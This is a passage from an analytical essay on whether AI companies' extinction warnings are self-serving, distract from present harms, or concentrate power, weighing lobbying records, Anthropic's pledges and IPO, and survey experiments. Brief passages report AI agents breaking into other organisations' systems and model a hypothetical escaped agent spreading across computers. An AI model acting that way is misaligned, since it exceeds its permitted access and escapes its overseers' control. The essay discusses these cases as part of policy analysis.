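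Anthropic had some reason to be afraid. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock pointed out that a president who disliked one AI company could abuse emergency powers against it. Requiring the government to go to court would protect Anthropic from that, but it would also protect a company with a dangerous model if its lawyers could delay the case.

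Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a basis for discussion that did not contain everything the company wanted. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the part on state laws. Amodei then went further than the draft in his November essay, proposing a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model helps build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, so its current practice would not meet this rule. The proposal is weaker evidence than the draft until it appears in a bill that Anthropic's lobbyists are working to pass.

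Sacks and thezvi both call Anthropic's lobbying self-serving but predict opposite results. Sacks expects an approval process so slow that it stifles the industry, while thezvi worries that states will lose the power to pass stronger laws in exchange for a federal law too weak to restrain anybody. The October draft fits thezvi's description much better.

The companies' plans for evaluators raise a similar concern. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models with the developers' consent. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to create their own terms for audits and choose particular evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Stosz now works for a firm that evaluates models, so he also has an interest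 in how such contracts are written.

Spending on lobbyists has grown quickly. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, when Meta spent $5.1 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Each set a new record from July to September, Anthropic with $2.11 million and OpenAI with $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

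These totals are weak evidence about the warnings. Nvidia, whose chief executive complains of excessive alarm about AI, spent $2.15 million in the same three months, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Lobbying is also cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $5.64 million in the first nine months of 2026, about 17 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue. The lobbyists' requests are more informative. OpenAI, for instance, sought protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information. Companies would need some such protection to warn one another about escaped models, but it could also help them coordinate for less worthy purposes.

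Early in the election campaign, the larger sums came from people who wanted less AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. OpenAI's president was therefore helping to fund a campaign against a supporter of AI regulation, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation in 2023.

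On the evidence so far, the capture charge is partly right, but Sacks is wrong about who would gain and how. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to shape regulation in their own interest. Anthropic has sought a federal law that would shield it from hostile officials and from state legislatures, and both companies want a large say in who examines them. There is much less evidence that they are using fear to crush start-ups, which their proposals mostly exempt. Congress also hasn't yet passed a law that either company could have captured. The capture charge would become much stronger if Congress enacted the October draft unchanged and the companies then chose lenient auditors.

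### Danger as a selling point

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise paradise from AI and people who predict doom both overestimate what the software can do. On this view, those who predict doom help those who sell AI, because both describe a program that produces plausible text as if it were a mind with powers of its own. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that announcing that a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and so raises its market value.

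Luccioni and LaCroix also compare alarm about AI to a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public outrage out of proportion to the harm that provokes it. Officials and newspapers usually direct such a panic at a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the heads of AI companies direct this one at their own product while asking for money to build it faster.

Critics who call the warnings advertising often cite GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) remarks that GPT-2 now looks primitive and did not destroy civilisation. OpenAI had warned of fake news and spam, though, so civilisation's survival does not refute its warning. The episode did bring a research project a great deal of publicity, which is enough to support the advertising charge.

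Anthropic's share offering gave critics a stronger argument. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude, its AI model, helps to build the next. In his public essays, Amodei treats the same process as a danger that calls for legislation. The columnist Parmy Olson had already pointed to the contradiction in September, asking in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* why runaway machine intelligence would be safer if it started at Anthropic.

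An alarming sentence in a share offering may be a legal disclosure rather than a sales pitch. American law requires a company to disclose the main risks of buying its shares, and doing so helps protect it from investors who later claim they weren't warned. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the possibility of ending civilisation.

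Danger by itself is also unlikely to attract customers. A bank that buys software to handle its accounts wants the software to be capable and obedient, and a warning that it might escape control suggests only that it is capable. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that rogue AI could bring lawsuits, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. He added that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. If the warnings help to sell Claude, they probably do so by making customers want a careful supplier.

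### Warnings that cost something

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to both charges on Astral Codex Ten. He called the theories of a corporate plot "clearly false" because experts who do not work for AI companies are as worried as those who do, the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plot would be a remarkably stupid way to make money.

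For the views of outside experts, Alexander cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, many of whom took the risk of extinction seriously, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field. Hinton had worked at Google but left in 2023 to warn the public. These experts' views make it hard to argue that companies invented the danger, but companies may still gain from warnings that other people give sincerely.

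Campaign groups are less clearly independent. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is associated with a fund that supports several organisations that warn about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work. Tallinn's grants alone suggest this is an exaggeration, but researchers who hope for money from Anthropic's founders have a reason to be polite about the company.

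Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed the dangers of AI before their AI companies existed, so they could not have been protecting those companies. In 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

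Altman's 2015 post is less helpful to Alexander's case where it says that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman already had a view about who should benefit from the rules before he had a company that could benefit from them. A sincere belief in danger can lead a person to start a company, and if they believe theirs is the safe one, its commercial success will look to them like a public service.

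Events partly support the claim that a plot to profit from the warnings would be stupid. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies over the danger of losing control of AI, and quoted the companies' leaders on how severe the threat was. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. The writer Newport argues that the companies are building what they describe as weapons, and mentions a call by the AI critic Gary Marcus for a boycott of their consumer products. Still, investors invested $81.3 billion in Anthropic during this period, so the warnings cannot have deterred many of them.

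Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September counts against the theory that AI companies control the warnings. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he believed that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job.

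Sacks questioned how spontaneous the resignation was. *Follow the Power*, by amuseonx, recounts that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon announced that he had left, and that people at advocacy groups were among the first to spread his post. Coxon produced no hidden document, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." These are fair reasons to treat his warning as a forecast rather than a disclosure, but they do not make it an advertisement for Anthropic. Even though somebody probably briefed the newspaper in advance, the message was that the company was gambling with people's lives.

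Anthropic nevertheless tried to use the attention. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company answered Coxon by saying it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over similar fears and advised Coxon before he resigned, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for stronger action. He thinks the danger is real and that by warning of it, the companies make it less likely that anyone will stop them.

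### Pauses and a weakened pledge

Giving up sales for safety is better evidence of a company's motives than publishing an essay. Amodei listed several such sacrifices in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI (in thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, while selected partners used them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Its filters against biological weapons also block so many harmless requests that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists.

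In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Amodei announced the delay after the share sale, so the announcement could not have helped sell the shares.

OpenAI has slowed down too, pausing training of its most advanced models in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These decisions must have cost money. But they followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the company was containing a problem as well as acting on principle. An OpenAI spokesperson then cited the training pause to journalists as evidence of responsible conduct.

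Anthropic also withdrew a safety promise in February 2026. Under the safety policy it adopted in 2023, it had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It also promises regular public risk reports and safety efforts that at least match those of competitors.

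Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while others continued, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). The argument is coherent, and a company in second place may well be right that stopping would leave the race to less careful rivals. But the original promise was valuable only because it applied even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is high enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

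The November delay shows that Anthropic can still slow down without the old pledge, and how much now depends on the company's own judgement. Calvin's list of complaints included agreements to buy $500 billion of computing and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters on the list better, including the draft bill. thezvi accepts that many of the company's sacrifices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

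### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 had ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories, and the number later passed 1,000. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. According to Exame, they also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

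Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic's leaders warned the public about self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that no one will survive if anyone builds superintelligence in the present race. Critics like these don't see the companies' profits as a reason to doubt the danger. They object that Anthropic's good reputation makes a deadly race look respectable.

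Many other signatories had different reasons. Guillaume Verdon wants AI development to go faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and Mary Rasenberger leads an authors' association involved in disputes over using books to train models. Their agreement is therefore evidence about Anthropic's reputation more than about the risk of extinction. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who declined to sign, thought the wording too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding.

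The website Dossier published the retort that the signatories also want power, since several of their organisations campaign for international control of chips and research. That is true of some of them and is a good reason to examine their proposals as closely as Anthropic's, but it does not answer their complaint about the company.

The charge that the warnings are advertising doesn't explain why they exist. The company leaders gave them before they had anything to sell, and people who gave up money to leave the companies have repeated them. The case that Anthropic profits from its reputation for caution is stronger, because that reputation would be worth little to customers or investors who thought AI harmless. Nobody has measured how much it is worth, and a company can prosper in this market without it, as Nvidia did when it reached a value of nearly $6 trillion while its chief executive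 was telling people not to be so alarmed.

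## Do the warnings hide present harms or concentrate power?

A warning can do damage even if nobody makes money from it. Talk of extinction may draw attention away from people AI is already harming. It may also help a few companies or governments gain power that would be hard to take back. Critics often make both complaints together, but each needs its own evidence, because a warning could help someone gain power without distracting anyone from present harms.

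### Attention to present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes them as concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

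Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained the same month that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. El Louadi draws on her later work when he calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of power. The political scientist Bremmer (2026) made a similar complaint in *The AI risks being ignored*, published in September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. He suggested that the risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about.

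O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the debate neglects people such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and the residents of Boxtown, a largely Black district of Memphis. He says that Elon Musk's AI company puts 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air there, while Musk warns that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The pollution is a real grievance, but Musk could pollute Memphis and talk about extinction without the talk hiding the pollution. Anyone who claims that it does would need to explain how talk of extinction draws attention away from the pollution.

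Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, suggest that the warnings could distract from present harms because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. But interest in AI's future might equally draw attention away from some unrelated subject, or make people curious about everything else AI does.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. According to this argument, the warnings increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, allow companies to steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future systems, and these effects leave present harms unaddressed. Swoboda and colleagues find most of these steps unsupported.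 Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but by playing down dangers.

One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The researchers set out their argument clearly enough for an opponent to challenge particular steps, and some are weak. For example, they cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive contracts to keep employees from reporting safety risks. They infer that the company was suppressing talk of all harms rather than using distant ones as a distraction, but a company could do both.

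### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to content rather than tone.

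Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed these ratings on average, compared with the control group. The P-values account for the large number of hypotheses tested and measure how easily chance could produce a difference that large. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

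| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

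The headlines thus made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms: in the second experiment, the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points. Each participant in that experiment rated one statement about immediate harms, chosen at random. In the third, larger experiment, participants rated all of the statements, and the fall disappeared. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible, but one as large as the earlier fall is unlikely.

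People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper predates the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed this.

The experiments provide little evidence about institutions. A person filling in a survey can give every danger a ten, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them. If it spends four days on extinction, six are left for everything else, even if its members are just as worried about biased hiring software as before. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading five headlines, which is very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language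 Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Laws, grants and headlines

The warnings reached governments quickly. The president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). Governments' later actions are mixed evidence that the warnings distract from present harms.

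President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. O'Sullivan concedes that it mentioned civil rights and labour but points out that its strongest requirements applied to developers of models above a computing threshold. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so both sides lost what they had gained. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of catastrophe distracted from present harms.

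Britain fits the charge better. Three of the four discussions about risks at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned subjects related to extinction. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That set aside some present harms, but the new priorities included others, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers therefore seem to have favored security over fairness more than they favored preventing future harms over present ones. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords had already called fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

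Funding for work on present harms did not collapse after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Still, nobody knows how much these funders would have given, or what the executive order would have contained, if the debate had been about warehouse workers instead.

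The press is the hardest case to judge. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google data showing that search interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady while extinction was in the news, but searches are poor evidence of what editors print. A count of headlines would also miss harms that neither side of the debate was discussing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual lists of immediate harms fit poorer countries badly too, and mentions the misinformation wars Kenya went through before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

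Harms can also stay hidden for reasons unrelated to warnings of extinction. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (February 2026) that frontier developers have no coherent policies on military use and keep the wording vague to preserve their options. OpenAI banned all military use in 2021 and relaxed the ban in 2024. When journalists learned that the American military was using OpenAI's open models in a trial of drone swarms, a spokesperson said the trial would have to comply with the company's usage policy, which Shoker thinks can be read in several ways. Secrecy about contracts and battlefields hides the consequences for civilians in war zones.

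The division between present and future harms has become less clear since 2023. The attack on Hugging Face harmed the company, and people who fear extinction also see it as an early sign of worse to come. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock. If the second kind is possible, work on today's harms is also work on catastrophic risk. But the two only partly overlap. Removing racist text from a model's training data, for example, would help people now but would not help stop the model from escaping.

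The best test of the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary people from AI's present harms went against it. The claim remains plausible for governments, with Britain as the main example, but there is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

### The case that warnings concentrate power

On the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest dangers of technology have historically come from the people who control it. They argued that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to use AI to accumulate wealth and power, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would entrench them. Lazar and colleagues were wary of people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". They doubted the fourth premise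 set out earlier, that the proposed controller is fit.

They also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If such systems were a long way off, as Lazar and colleagues believed most signatories thought, other dangers were more urgent. Amodei now writes of serious danger within a year, so critics cannot as easily answer him by saying that runaway AI is remote, but they have more reason to ask why his company keeps building it.

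In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the study of existential risk from within the field. They argued that its most influential approach, which they call techno-utopian, rests on moral views that few people share and mixes the study of extinction with a particular vision of humanity's future. They worried that this approach recommended dangerous countermeasures and that others could easily misuse it to justify exceptional powers. They wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Their criticism does not depend on the danger being small, and they consider research on global catastrophes vital.

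Gebru and Torres (2024) make a more sweeping accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose ideas they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people trying to build artificial general intelligence have inherited discriminatory attitudes from that tradition, centralise power, and use the language of safety to escape accountability. An idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is true. Their engineering argument is better. Engineers can set a definite standard for testing a program that reads X-rays, but nobody can say what a machine meant to do everything would have to do to pass. This is a reason to build narrower systems, and many people who fear extinction would agree.

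Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but promises about general AI concern a future too vague for anyone to check. This "deep hype" can therefore attract money and attention for years. Investors who promise to protect humanity can then present their gambles as a moral duty and themselves as the proper stewards of technology. The description fits talk of humanity's destiny among the stars better than it fits Amodei's botnet forecast, which has a deadline, after which the public can check it.

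In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West describe how power can shift without any new law. They argue that governments have never agreed how much risk to human life from AI is acceptable. AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, citing an arms race and existential danger, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and Myers West think this speeds up the military's adoption of AI and lowers safety standards, so warnings about human survival could make it easier to deploy unreliable weapons.

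Oldenburg and Papyshev connect warnings of extinction with centralised control and government by experts. They also find a kind of fatalism among some critics of the industry, who see the harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. People who believe either story too firmly have less reason to take part in decisions.

### A threat without limit

The risk of extinction seems to justify almost any control. In the earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, the controller cuts the probability of disaster from *p* to *q*. If the disaster is extinction, the loss *L* is so large that the downsides of control, *C*, hardly seem to matter.

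But existential risk includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count. Let *r* be the probability that the new authority becomes one, and assume for the moment that this would be as bad as extinction. The cost of control then includes *r* × *L*. Leaving out the smaller costs, the test becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *r* × *L*, or simply *p* − *q* > *r*.

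The size of the threat cancels out of the comparison. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a controller that cuts the chance of extinction from 3 per cent to 2 per cent does more harm than good if it brings a 1.5 per cent chance of tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is only half as bad should halve *r* before comparing, and would accept the same controller, since 0.75 is less than 1. Nobody can estimate these probabilities so precisely. The algebra shows only that a person who takes extinction seriously cannot treat the danger of abuse as negligible.

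Emergency powers also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force more than 45 years later. Officials are much more likely to be blamed for ending an emergency too early than for keeping it going a year too long. The problem is worse with a disaster that has never happened, because people can cite each quiet year as proof that the controls are working.

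### Power without controls

Power over AI is already concentrated and would probably stay that way if developers were left alone, although critics of concentration sometimes write as if it would stay widely spread without outside control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan cites the episode to show that talk of saving humanity gives way to profit. It also shows that investment and computing power can concentrate authority without a regulator.

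Many people who warn of catastrophe also fear concentrated power. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns about states, companies or rogue groups gaining control of a superintelligence, though the institute expects the system itself to end up with the power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and centralised power came second with 23.5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems drew 21.6 per cent. The percentages don't show whether the same experts chose both power and dangerous capabilities, but the field as a whole does not treat concentrated power as a rival concern to be played down.

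This reply answers critics who would leave AI unregulated. It gives less support to any particular proposal, because a regulator can limit the companies' power or add to it. Shoker wrote during a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes" and the company refused. She found little to praise on either side. Amodei had said he might accept fully autonomous weapons in some cases once they were reliable, and she argued that democracy cannot depend on the goodwill of chief executives. In that dispute, more government control would have meant fewer restraints on military use.

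### Remedies for a fast danger

The critics have proposed ways to reduce catastrophic risk without giving anyone unlimited authority. A danger that spreads faster than institutions can respond would be a hard test for all of these proposals. Suppose an escaped AI agent has taken over 100 computers and the number doubles every two hours. A day later it would control about 400,000, and officials who met the next morning would be too late to prevent most of the damage.

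Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Sayash Kapoor. They recommend resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb and repair harm, over restricting who can have powerful models. They favour stronger cyberdefences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that restrictions will be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that if the world depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everybody.

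Resilience works well against the escaped agent because it takes effect before anyone notices the attack. If half of the computers the agent tries are already patched against its methods, its growth rate falls by about half. The number of computers it controls then doubles every four hours, reaching about 6,400 after a day instead of 400,000. The slower growth also gives officials time to act.

Society cannot prepare defences against some dangers in advance. It could not immunise people against a virus that someone had just designed, and making a vaccine takes months. A system cleverer than its opponents might find weaknesses that no defender had thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will outpace institutions in this way, largely because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology. Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own overconfident managers, but not from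 an attacker, who can use the technology without waiting for the hospital to adopt it.

Restriction can also support resilience. Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos models allowed time to build resilience, although the company chose which partners could use the models to strengthen their own systems. A permanent restriction could weaken resilience by preventing outside researchers from studying the systems they need to defend against.

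Public deliberation is too slow for the hours after an escape. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, needed months to reach its careful decision on recombinant DNA, and it had them because the city had obtained a halt to the research. Citizens can, however, decide beforehand what an official may do in an emergency, to whom and for how long. They can also take up a question that Lazar and colleagues thought people had neglected, whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building godlike AI at all. They have to answer that question before the system exists.

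Expiry dates don't hinder the response in the first hours of a crisis, because they take effect later, but their record is uneven. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, a program that became public only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, after the provision had briefly lapsed. The deadline forced a vote each time, but it restrained the government only after voters knew how the provision was being used.

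It also matters who can renew the power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force this way. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed their resolution. A stronger rule would end an emergency unless the legislature voted to continue it. For AI, a short expiry date suits an order to shut down one faulty system better than it suits a limit on training, because companies could prepare a huge training run to start as soon as the limit lapsed.

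Independent review can follow emergency action without delaying it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, companies would have to obey orders while challenging them. Review can also reveal whether a power was useful. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the collection of phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. That finding informed Congress's decision about the programme in 2015.

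The board's later history shows how much a review board can depend on the person it reviews. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to do most of its work. A national AI regulator would still face courts, newspapers and foreign governments that it could not dismiss. A world authority that controlled every large group of chips would face fewer such checks, so its founders would have to give the power to inspect and suspend it to people whom the authority could neither appoint nor remove.

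## Is a warning less credible because it serves its author?

Anthropic gains from its reputation for caution, and some people take that as a reason to disbelieve its warnings. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further in September 2026, when he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suggested that the people predicting one had motives of their own (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He may be right about their motives, but that would not support his estimate of zero.

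The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a claim is false from how people came to believe it. According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term in 1934. A standard example, recounted in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), concerns the first public smoking ban, which Nazi Germany introduced. Hitler disliked smoking and funded research on its dangers. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that overwhelming independent evidence shows smoking is harmful, and that people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

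The Nazis made the same mistake when they condemned scientific theories for their "Jewish origin". The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin and whose work they condemned, insisted in 1938 that where a theory came from and whether it is justified are separate questions.

The origin of a claim can still be evidence of whether it is true. Srinivasan notes that a belief would have to be true if it came from an all-knowing god who never lies. Ordinary speakers are less reliable, but their track records are also evidence. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) analyses the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler favoured it. In three experiments, people's judgements of the argument varied with the probabilities that ought to affect them. In Boudry's example, the origin is irrelevant because there is so much other evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence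 about an AI catastrophe, so people rely more on what insiders say, which makes the insiders' honesty more important.

### Explaining a belief away

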